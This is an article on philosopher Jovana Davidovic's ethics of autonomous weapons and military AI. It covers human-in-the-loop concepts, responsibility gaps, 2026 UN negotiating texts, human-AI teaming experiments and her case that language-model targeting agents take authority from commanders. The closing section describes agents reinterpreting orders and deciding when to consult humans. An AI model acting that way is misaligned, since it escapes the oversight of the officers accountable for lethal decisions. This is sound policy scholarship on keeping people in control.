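# Jovana Davidovic on the ethics of military AI and autonomous weapons

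## Davidovic's career and the debate over human control of weapons

Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher at the University of Iowa who works on the ethics of war and, since about 2020, on the ethics of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). She is also a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and chief ethics officer of BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms. Most governments, humanitarian organisations and scholars who write about AI weapons agree that people should keep control of them. Davidovic asks which harms that control would prevent, at which point in the use of a weapon, and through what sort of human action. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argued that people can control AI in various ways, and that governments need a careful taxonomy of these before they can write policies that reduce any risk.

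### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law at Newcastle University, quotes this definition in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. The definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. It covers a fairly simple loitering munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source, but not a far more advanced program that ranks a thousand buildings as possible targets and passes the list to an officer.

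The ranking program is a form of AI decision support, software that finds, sorts or recommends while a person makes the decision. The best-known American system of this kind is Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to connect operators with sensor feeds and algorithms. Winter quotes Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, who called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are both used in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding and identifying a target to assessing the strike. American doctrine usually divides the chain into six steps: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose a weapon and plan the strike), engage and assess.

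Military writers describe people as in, on or out of the "loop" of machine action. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot fire without that person's approval, as when a drone crew must release each missile. A person is on the loop if the weapon can fire by itself while the person watches and can intervene. For example, a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor stands ready to stop it. People are out of the loop when they can no longer intervene, as after the launch of a loitering munition that has no radio link to its crew.

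These labels normally refer only to the decision to strike, but the kill chain contains many decisions. Suppose software finds a building, fixes its position and puts it at the top of a list, and an officer approves the strike after a few seconds of review. The officer is in the loop, but the label does not indicate how much of the outcome the officer decided.

### From just war theory to AI

Davidovic came to military AI and autonomous weapons from just war theory, the part of ethics that deals with when states may go to war and how they may fight. Two of its rules, both also found in the law of armed conflict, apply to every attack. Distinction, which philosophers often call discrimination, requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attackers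 anticipate. Distinction depends partly on recognizing targets, which engineers can test a machine on against known answers, but there is no agreed scale for weighing lives against military advantage, as proportionality requires.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer set out the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal moral right to kill one another, whether or not their cause is just. Revisionists, most prominently Jeff McMahan, reject this equality. They are also called individualists because they apply the moral rules of self-defence between individuals to war. On their view, a person becomes liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, not merely by belonging to an army. A soldier who defends a country against aggression has therefore done nothing to forfeit the right to life, while some civilians may bear part of the responsibility for an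 unjust war.

Davidovic has written on the moral and legal sides of this dispute. Her publications include *Reconsidering the Legal Equality of Combatants* (2020) and a 2017 chapter on how the rules of conduct in war can model the moral justifications for killing. The individualist view also sets a higher standard for an ideal targeting decision. A camera can pick out a uniform or a rifle, but it cannot show whether the person carrying the rifle shares responsibility for an unjust war. Human soldiers can rarely tell either, which is one reason many revisionists accept simpler rules in law than in morality.

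Davidovic worked at the Australian National University's Center for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics in Canberra before moving to the University of Iowa, where she has a secondary appointment at the law school and the Center for Human Rights. Her work on AI grew out of her earlier research. Zaluska (2025) reported for the University of Iowa that Davidovic had spent her career on discrimination and proportionality, and that AI-enabled weapons and decision support complicated both. A year at the US Naval Academy gave her time to work on the problem. According to PRIO, she was a resident fellow at the academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in 2021–22 and remains a senior research fellow there.

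"When these things fail, they can fail on a grand scale," Davidovic told the university's *Iowa Magazine* in an interview quoted in *BABL AI Ethics Chief Awarded $1M Grant* (Werner, 2026). A soldier who misreads a scene causes one wrongful strike, but a fault in a classifier can recur wherever an army uses the same software. In the same interview, Davidovic said she believed AI could cure cancer and solve climate change, but that AI which does more harm than good is not worth the effort. At BABL AI, which has audited and certified AI systems since 2018, she advises organisations in healthcare, insurance, finance and government on similar judgments about civilian systems.

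### The responsibility gap

Much of the pressure for human control comes from a worry about blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the worry its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn in general. Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour to a sufficient degree.
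2. A machine that keeps learning, or that chooses its own targets, can act in ways that neither its programmers nor the commander who sends it out could foresee or control.
3. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself. Sparrow's reason is that nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
4. So such a machine can kill people without anyone being responsible for their deaths.
5. Fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
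6. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias supplied the first two premises and the idea of the gap, and Sparrow added the fifth premise and the conclusion about war. The argument depends most on the second premise, and critics usually start there. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and launches it anyway seems responsible for taking that risk, much as a driver is responsible for setting off with bad brakes. Sparrow answered that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its particular choices. Whether that answer succeeds depends on how unpredictable a real weapon is within the area and time for which a commander releases it, which varies greatly between systems.

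Davidovic states the worry more broadly than Sparrow, who considered the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the commanding officer and the machine itself. In the abstract of her 2025 paper *Bridging Responsibility Gaps for Warfighting AI*, listed on the philosophy index PhilPeople, she writes that the gap opens if no individual or group anywhere in a system's life cycle, from design to deployment, meets the conditions for responsibility. That life cycle also involves people outside Sparrow's list, such as testers and buyers. The paper's title suggests that she does not see the gap as a reason to give up on such weapons altogether.

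Human control seems to be a direct remedy, because if a person controls the weapon, the second premise is false and somebody is answerable for each death. The control must be substantial enough to satisfy the first premise, so whether the remedy works depends largely on what governments mean when they promise human control.

### How governments have worded the demand

The earliest official wording comes from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats later explained to other governments that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgment before launch, in deciding where, when and why to use the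 weapon, and need not control it manually.

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. The paper starts from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts it does not have substantial control. The word "meaningful" therefore excludes empty approval, but it does not specify how much knowledge, time or power to intervene a person needs.

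By 2022 Davidovic thought that using the phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" had become routine. She opened an essay for the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, which appears in the U.S. Naval Academy's *What's Wrong with Wanting a Human in the Loop?* (2022), by recalling that well over half the talks at a recent conference on AI weapons had discussed meaningful human control. She called that phrase "now outdated", said that appropriate human judgment had succeeded it as the more popular term, and doubted that human control was the cure-all her colleagues thought it was.

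Diplomats combined the two. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts has done most of the drafting. Winter quotes the text that the group's chair put forward in April 2026, under which "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. The chair's text also spelled out some of what this involves. States were to:

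- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command;
- make sure that people can adequately anticipate and control the effects;
- prevent the system from significantly modifying the parameters of its mission;
- keep the ability to deactivate it in time;
- confine it to a defined area.

Winter thinks this list is good but incomplete, because it doesn't settle how far an operator must be able to intervene during an attack. Proposals range from the power to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control at all times. Winter prefers the stricter proposals, chiefly because AI systems can reproduce the biases of their training data and designers, and cites a warning from the State of Palestine that a system might treat every man of military age as a combatant. Winter also quotes a legal scholar on the other side, Tim McFarland, who finds no rule in the law of armed conflict that necessarily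 rules out some reliance on machines. A government can accept McFarland's point and still favour human control as a way to obey the law, but it then needs to explain which violations that control would prevent.

A parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) covers military AI as a whole, including decision support. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. In the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul, the participating governments called for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI. The summit documents are not binding, and the United States and China did not join the A Coruña declaration.

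### The wording at the end of 2026

Both the American and the UN wording came under pressure in 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving any strike in advance. The deadline fell in September, and as of late that month the government had not published a new directive, so the 2023 version was the latest public one.

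In the same month the UN expert group held its last session before a review conference of the whole convention. *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats used the end of the session to remove several safeguards from the text. They did so in the final 15 hours, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). A fuller summary of the newspaper's report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), lists three of the deletions: a requirement that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a requirement to consider ethics in their use, and human review, before a strike, of targets that an AI system has identified. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The diplomats removed specific duties that would have given content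 to the general phrase about judgment and control, which is not itself among the three deletions. Of these duties, human review of targets is the closest to what most people imagine when they hear "human control".

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, as Jamey Keaten recounts in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but the conference did not agree to open them.

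Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts through the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the two news agencies also report that states will work on an instrument until 2028 and have not decided whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement for a divided world. The outcome keeps every major military power in the talks but leaves the human role without an agreed legal definition for at least two more years.

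### The Norwegian project

Davidovic's largest current project is a study of how to manage the ethical risks of AI-enabled weapons. Davidovic leads it at PRIO with Greg Reichberg, and it runs from January 2025 to June 2028. The Research Council of Norway has granted it 11.5 million kroner, about 1.03 million US dollars. The main partners are the Norwegian defence and foreign ministries, the Norwegian Red Cross and Georgetown University.

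According to PRIO's *Ethical Risk Management for AI-Enabled Weapons*, the project starts from the assumption that researchers should look at the whole targeting process and the whole life cycle of every AI tool in it. The team therefore maps the tasks in each, from development and testing through procurement to use in the field, and looks for places where the interaction of people and machines could reduce a risk. According to Zaluska, the researchers also do field work and interview developers and buyers to learn how they make decisions in practice. They plan to produce clearer definitions of key terms, guidance for policymakers, and risk assessment tools for manufacturers, procurement officials, investors and users.

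Such a map can show where human judgment enters long before anyone approves a strike, for example when a buyer decides which test results are good enough. Its accuracy will depend on how much companies and armed forces will disclose about systems they have strong reasons to keep secret. The ministries and the Red Cross are also meant to bring the findings to governments and UN meetings, where the phrase "human control" is still under negotiation.

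## What human control is for, and when Davidovic thinks it fails

Davidovic argued in 2023 that the phrase "meaningful human control" covers remedies for several separate problems, and she does not offer another definition of it. She thinks a government has to identify which problem it wants to solve before it can decide who should control a system, at what stage, and with what information. The readings of control she mentions range from somebody pressing a button each time the system acts to oversight of how an organisation develops, buys and uses the system.

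### Five purposes

Davidovic distinguished five purposes of human control. They apply to parole, medicine and welfare as well as to war, and a single demand for control can serve more than one of them.

| Purpose | Where the person belongs | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever tests show that a person reduces errors, usually during deployment | When the system tends to fail, and sometimes what data it learned from |
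| Responsibility and accountability | At any stage, as long as the assignment is clear | Enough to form a justified belief about the system |
| Morality and dignity | At the last step before the harm | The grounds for harming this particular person |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people whom the decision affects | Enough about the process and the result to consent or object |
| Institutional stability | Where the public can see a person in charge | Possibly nothing |

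Davidovic said little about the information that dignity and institutional stability require, so those two entries in the last column are inferences from her account.

Her example of democratic engagement is a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Even if the tool is accurate and makes equally few errors for every racial group, prisoners may still have a claim to understand and challenge their own scores. Institutional stability is the oddest purpose, because the appearance of control can be enough to serve it. A backup driver in a self-driving car may reassure pedestrians without changing the accident rate. Davidovic says only that reassuring pedestrians calls for a different arrangement from preventing accidents, not whether it is a good reason to employ the driver. It is easy to confuse the appearance of control with actual control. According to *Humanwashing* (2026), claims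 that a human "in the loop" automatically assures oversight are so common online that they dominate AI-generated search summaries of the subject.

The designs can diverge widely, for example in an automated system that defends a military base. Its software might be able to fire on anyone who wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and walks towards the perimeter.

If the army wants a human there for safety, it should test the system with and without an operator who approves each shot, and keep whichever arrangement makes fewer mistakes. The better arrangement may depend on the threat. An operator with two minutes to watch a man on foot may notice that what looks like a rocket launcher is a rolled-up carpet, but one with three seconds to approve a shot at an incoming drone may only add delay. Both operators mainly need to know when the software goes wrong.

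Responsibility doesn't require someone to approve each shot. The army can name as responsible the officer who sets the area, the hours and the description of a target, and the official who accepted the test results. Both need those results before the system is used.

On most accounts, dignity requires that a person who can see the individual and has enough time to refuse decides on each death, even if needing this approval makes the system less accurate. An army that wants both safety and dignity may therefore have to choose between an operator whose involvement leads to more deaths and a weapon that kills without a human decision.

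According to PRIO (2025), the taxonomy Davidovic called for in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* sorts human engagement by purpose, type and target, and builds on discussions at a United Nations conference in Geneva that year. The target is whatever the policy governs, and the type is the kind of involvement. Examples of types in Davidovic (2026), *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, are control, judgment, deliberation, and the preservation of human intent or values. The officer who writes the base's target description can preserve an intent without deliberating about any particular person.

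A policy must also state which process humans are meant to control. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) points out that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the term "loop". Unlike Davidovic, though, he wants meaningful human control to be the standard for all AI used in targeting, with different means of control at different stages, and he thinks American practice already comes close to this. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, likewise argues that meaningful human control has concrete implications for procurement, training and authorisation. A standard with specific duties at each stage would address much of Davidovic's complaint about vagueness, but it would still have to specify which purpose comes first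 when two purposes conflict, as they do at the base.

Wood et al. make a similar complaint about her own vocabulary, listing a 2025 work of hers among those that use "AI" in a diffuse and imprecise way. The criticism matters for a taxonomy of human roles because a person operating a missile-defence gun has very different tasks from one using a program that ranks buildings.

### Responsibility at several stages

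Davidovic separates accountability from responsibility, which needs a person. Accountability can require only knowing why a system produced one decision and not another, so that a court, for instance, can check the reasons. Software such as LIME may supply that knowledge by varying an input many times and fitting a simple model to the results, which shows roughly which features drove the decision.

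Responsibility can also be legal or moral. A legislature can create legal responsibility through strict liability, which makes a system's owner answer for its failures even if the owner did nothing wrong. Moral responsibility depends on what a person did and knew, so a law that makes a defence ministry pay for wrongful deaths does not determine whether anyone deserves blame for them. Davidovic divides moral responsibility by its consequences into blame, liability to defensive harm and liability to punitive harm. On some accounts, a careful driver whose car veers towards a pedestrian deserves no blame, but the pedestrian may still harm the driver in self-defence.

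An army can divide responsibility among the people who develop, buy and field a system. Davidovic thinks the division can follow existing chains of responsibility or even be arbitrary, as long as it is clear. But the responsible person needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief. Without one, that person might never be justified in using the system, and on some accounts their ignorance would also excuse them from responsibility for bad outcomes.

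A law can close a legal responsibility gap by naming who is responsible. The moral gap is harder to close, because naming an officer doesn't give that officer foresight or control. Good test results can provide some of both. If realistic tests of the base-defence system show one wrongful shot in a thousand, an officer who switches it on knows the size of the risk and decides where and for how long to run it. Sparrow's doubt about blaming the officer for one particular death remains, but we ordinarily hold people morally responsible for harms that result from risks they knowingly and wrongly impose. The gap is most serious if the tests did not resemble the battlefield, because then nobody has a justified belief about the error rate.

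Assigning responsibility arbitrarily can also produce scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, proposes grades of responsibility. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear a different kind of responsibility from one who followed protocols in good faith.

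### When a person makes the system worse

Davidovic had already set out her doubts about human control in her 2022 essay, written after the U.S. Naval Academy conference. She granted there that people can control a weapon without triggering each shot. Aegis, the American warship defence system, can engage more than a hundred targets at once, and its commander controls it by choosing "doctrines" in advance. These may set a highly automatic response to one kind of threat and require human approval for another. The commander's intent shapes what the system does, even without a separate decision on every missile.

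Davidovic argued that if a weapon works better without human approval of its shots, it is very hard to justify keeping the human for safety's sake. Her possible examples of such weapons included a ship's self-defence system in automatic mode and CODE, an American project for groups of drones that work together under one supervisor. When hundreds of drones share information and change their behaviour in real time, a person can hardly follow how they arrived at a recommendation.

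Most of the evidence on human-machine teams comes from civilian tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises their results. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but this loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Teams lost accuracy in decision tasks but gained in creating content. They usually beat both the people and the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%.

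Some newer human-AI teams do better. In the question-answering experiment of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people could keep their own answer or switch to one from an AI teammate. The teams got 81.7% of answers right, while people alone got slightly more than a third. Even choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have got only about three quarters right. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, so people rarely overruled the AIs outright. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of sleep recordings, experts with AI help were typically no better than the AI at marking individual events, but they often did better on the overall counts that matter to clinicians if they used the AI as a quality-control step. These results support Davidovic's claim that the right place for a person is an empirical question,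 but they do not show that armies should generally remove people.

Experiments with military themes point in different directions. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with an enemy or ally symbol, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online, and their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them that it could be wrong. But the participants were not a military sample,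 they weren't told whether their earlier answers had been right, and the researchers did not intend the memory task to resemble real targeting.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from a 2022 survey. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft by its wings and tail, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could revise the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which suggests that they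 used the kind of information Davidovic thinks an overseer needs. The cadets' training may explain why they switched to wrong answers less often than the public, but the experiment cannot prove that.

In the same study, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. The 516 cadet trials make up nearly all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include many in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Distrust can still cause deaths, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system, according to Kahn and colleagues. People may also resist machines more on moral questions than on perceptual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers for ethical decisions in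 the military, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. That finding is based on participants' written reasons, while Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people actually deferred to the machine.

A defender of human control can reply that all these experiments have a right answer, while proportionality has none that everyone accepts. DiNapoli quotes the British air marshal Brian Burridge, who says that under the law a human at the end of the chain is expected to make the final assessment of proportionality. If so, accuracy scores cannot show that a weapon "works better" without that person. Santoro answers that commanders should decide in advance how much risk to civilians they will accept, because an operator under fire cannot weigh it consistently. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than rely on them to overrule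 single shots. Advance rules make decisions more consistent, but they help less if the system cannot detect facts that bear on proportionality, such as a crowd that has just gathered.

### Testing until the operator agrees

Davidovic argues that human oversight can be an illusion even with enough time and a clear explanation. On a search-and-destroy mission with CODE, the operator appears to exercise control at three points: drawing a box on the map, confirming the targets that the drones find, and approving the plan of attack. But developers test such a weapon together with its trained operators, and if the combination performs badly, they often change the display or the training until it performs well.

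Davidovic asks readers to imagine software that shows officers how likely an object is to be a legitimate target, and that recognises targets better than people do. During tests, the staff keep distrusting it when the object is next to something that looks like a school bus but is not, or when lights flash in a corner of the screen. The developers remove the misleading information, and the staff then accept the software's correct answers much more often. An officer still makes the final decision, but the developers have arranged the display to make acceptance likely.

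One might answer that good instruments always work this way. A cockpit display without clutter gives a pilot more control, and an officer judges better when a false school bus is no longer there to mislead them. Whether human control is still meaningful after the tuning depends on what the officer does when the software is wrong. Developers could test this by including false recommendations and counting how many the operators reject. If operators accept those too, they add nothing to safety. Davidovic's example also involves a danger that she does not develop. In another town, the shape beside the target may be a real school bus, and the officer would need the information that the developers removed.

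Legal duties of oversight do not necessarily prevent this. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this a vague recognition of human fallibility. An officer can be aware of the bias and still see only what the display shows. Company policies raise a similar problem. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, grants that such a limit may have ethical value but worries that it makes the mere presence of a human authorising the strike seem like the central safeguard.

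### One target or a class of targets

Many supporters of human control object above all to weapons that choose their own targets. HARPY, an Israeli loitering munition, does so with radars. Davidovic asks what would be wrong with a similar weapon that attacked enemy ships or soldiers. Her argument runs as follows:

1. An operator may order a strike on one person because that person is in enemy territory, wears the enemy's uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base.
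2. An operator could instead give the same conditions to a base-defence system, which then fires on anyone who meets them.
3. If the information is of the same type and quality in both cases, the operator's distance from the final decision makes no moral difference in itself.
4. Only evidence about which arrangement works better can therefore justify a rule that a human must confirm each target.

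She accepts that if confirmation makes the system safer, the army ought to require it.

The third step depends on the words "same type and quality". An operator who orders a single strike has current information about a particular person, whereas one who writes a description in the morning has information only about a type of person, and only the machine observes whoever arrives in the afternoon. That person may be wounded or trying to surrender. A longer description could cover such cases, but only if somebody thought of them beforehand. This objection weakens as sensors and tests improve, so Davidovic could accept it and treat it as part of the empirical question.

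The dignity objection would apply even if a weapon's sensors were perfect. Its defenders hold that a person about to die is owed a decision by someone who understands what death is and could choose mercy. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic ask whether programming a system in advance is "really the same as making and affecting the in-the-moment decision to kill". In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell describes the related view that security depends on legal principles derived from fundamental morality, and that no government may reinterpret these principles to stay ahead in an arms race. On these views, a lower death toll alone cannot make the weapon acceptable.

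Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers Schwarz and Renic on consequentialist grounds. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it can show that the weapon obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in dense cities. Where they do meet it, rejecting them would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that a human makes the decision. He concedes that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He also doubts that the freedom to spare a lawful target makes war more humane, since soldiers capable of compassion are also subject to fear, anger and bias.

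Heller's reply works against people who expect human decisions to reduce the killing, but not against those who think a death without a human decision is a distinct wrong. A better reply to them is that artillery crews have long fired at positions without considering each soldier there, so if each death strictly required its own decision, much of ordinary warfare would be wrong. Some defenders of dignity may accept that result. Others can say that the crew at least decides to attack a particular group at a particular time, which nobody does when a machine is given a description and finds a match hours later.

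Davidovic does not resolve this dispute. In 2022 she wrote that any moral difference comes from what works better, which gives dignity no independent weight. A year later she listed dignity as a separate purpose of human control and acknowledged that, on most accounts, it requires a human as the final link in the kill chain. The two positions are compatible if the list only records what other people want from human control, but then she still needs a reason to reject the dignity claim in her argument about classes of targets. She also does not conclude that every accurate weapon is acceptable. In the 2022 essay she suggests that there may be cases in which armies should not use AI, such as killer robots with facial recognition.

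## Language-model agents in targeting, and testing as an alternative to human sign-off

In her April 2026 preprint, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic argues that armies cannot justifiably use language-model agents for data fusion or battle management in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. These agents are large language models joined to tools, memory and a control loop so that they can plan and act in several steps. Data fusion combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture of the battlefield, and battle management assigns drones, sensors and weapons to tasks. An officer might approve every strike and still not exercise the judgment that governments say they require. Davidovic objects to only some military agents. According to BABL AI, she spoke at the REAIM summit in February 2026 of a "subset" that is incompatible with permissible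 lethal force.

### What a data-fusion agent would do

In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older fusion software can do little with this request, because its programmers had to anticipate each goal, such as an alert when something crosses a perimeter, and its inputs had to share coordinates and labels. When sensors disagree, it probably displays the reading with the highest confidence. An agent could turn the commander's sentence into a search of all the available feeds. It might find that three cameras had picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, then name the likeliest truck and give its reasons. The commander may also conclude from that answer that the other trucks carry no hostage, so a mistake could be fatal.

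Davidovic has better evidence that armed forces want such agents than that they use them. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of War promises agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the arms company Anduril, but she concedes that there is no public evidence that it includes a language-model agent. She opens her summary for BABL AI by claiming that militaries around the world are deploying agents for these tasks. In the paper she writes that the extent of such use is unclear, though she later adds that agents are already used on battlefields in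 some forms.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) later reported, in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. But a model that answers an analyst's questions acts on its own far less than the agents Davidovic describes. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool closer to those agents, though the headline states an aim, not a result. Outside targeting, an American task force has "mapped out" a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

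Agents inside Maven could affect a great many decisions. In September a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

### How authority moves to the machine

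Davidovic distinguishes two kinds of authority. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, including choices that create obligations or assign responsibility. Epistemic authority is the right and obligation to form appropriate beliefs and judgments on which something important depends. Philosophers usually apply that term to experts whose beliefs others have good reason to adopt, but Davidovic emphasizes the obligation. She thinks four features of agents move both kinds of authority from people to machines.

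An agent with initiative can decide when the evidence is good enough and when a person gets a say. In older systems, people fix the confidence level at which the software must refer a case to a person. An agent can instead send another drone, or accept a lower confidence level because it has a record of tree shade changing the colour of a similar vehicle. Programmers can add a rule that it must consult a person, but if the language model interprets the rule, the model still decides when it applies.

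When a language-model agent interprets intelligence, some of the authority to decide what the evidence shows shifts from the officer to the agent. Suppose a drone films four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks. An agent may treat the mismatch as a clue instead of averaging the numbers or discarding one report. Because language models are partly random and hard to inspect, the officer may not be able to find out why the agent did this. That makes it harder for the officer to form a justified belief, and harder for anyone to assign responsibility later.

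When an agent pursues goals, normative authority shifts from the commander to the agent. Given the order "maintain air superiority over sector 7", an agent might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. Davidovic worries that the agent reinterprets what the commander wanted. Human staff officers also break orders into smaller tasks, but a commander can question them about how they read the order and hold them responsible for it.

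Dynamic memory shifts both kinds of authority because it changes the context in which the agent reaches conclusions and ranks tasks. An agent might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush in an earlier battle. Two situations that look identical to an officer can therefore lead to different recommendations, and the officer cannot easily tell whether the agent had relevant information or made a mistake.

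None of this rules out agents unless human judgment is necessary at these points. Davidovic notes that the UN draft text on autonomous weapons and the REAIM process both call for human judgment, although their supporters want it for different purposes. She proposes a minimum that should suit all of them, which is that human judgment must be a key part of how we would ordinarily explain and justify an outcome. It is not enough that the strike would not have happened without a human, since that can be true of someone who only presses a button. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a strike hits one target and not another. If agents do this work, human judgment in that part of the kill chain explains too little to meet the minimum.

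The minimum is not entirely clear, because Davidovic first asks for human judgment to be a "key part" of the explanation, but later only for judgment that "at least forms a part" of it. The weaker version is easy to meet, since the commander's decision to look for a hostage helps explain why soldiers stopped a particular truck. The stronger version requires ranking the causes of a strike, which people may do differently even when they agree on all the facts.

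### Three objections

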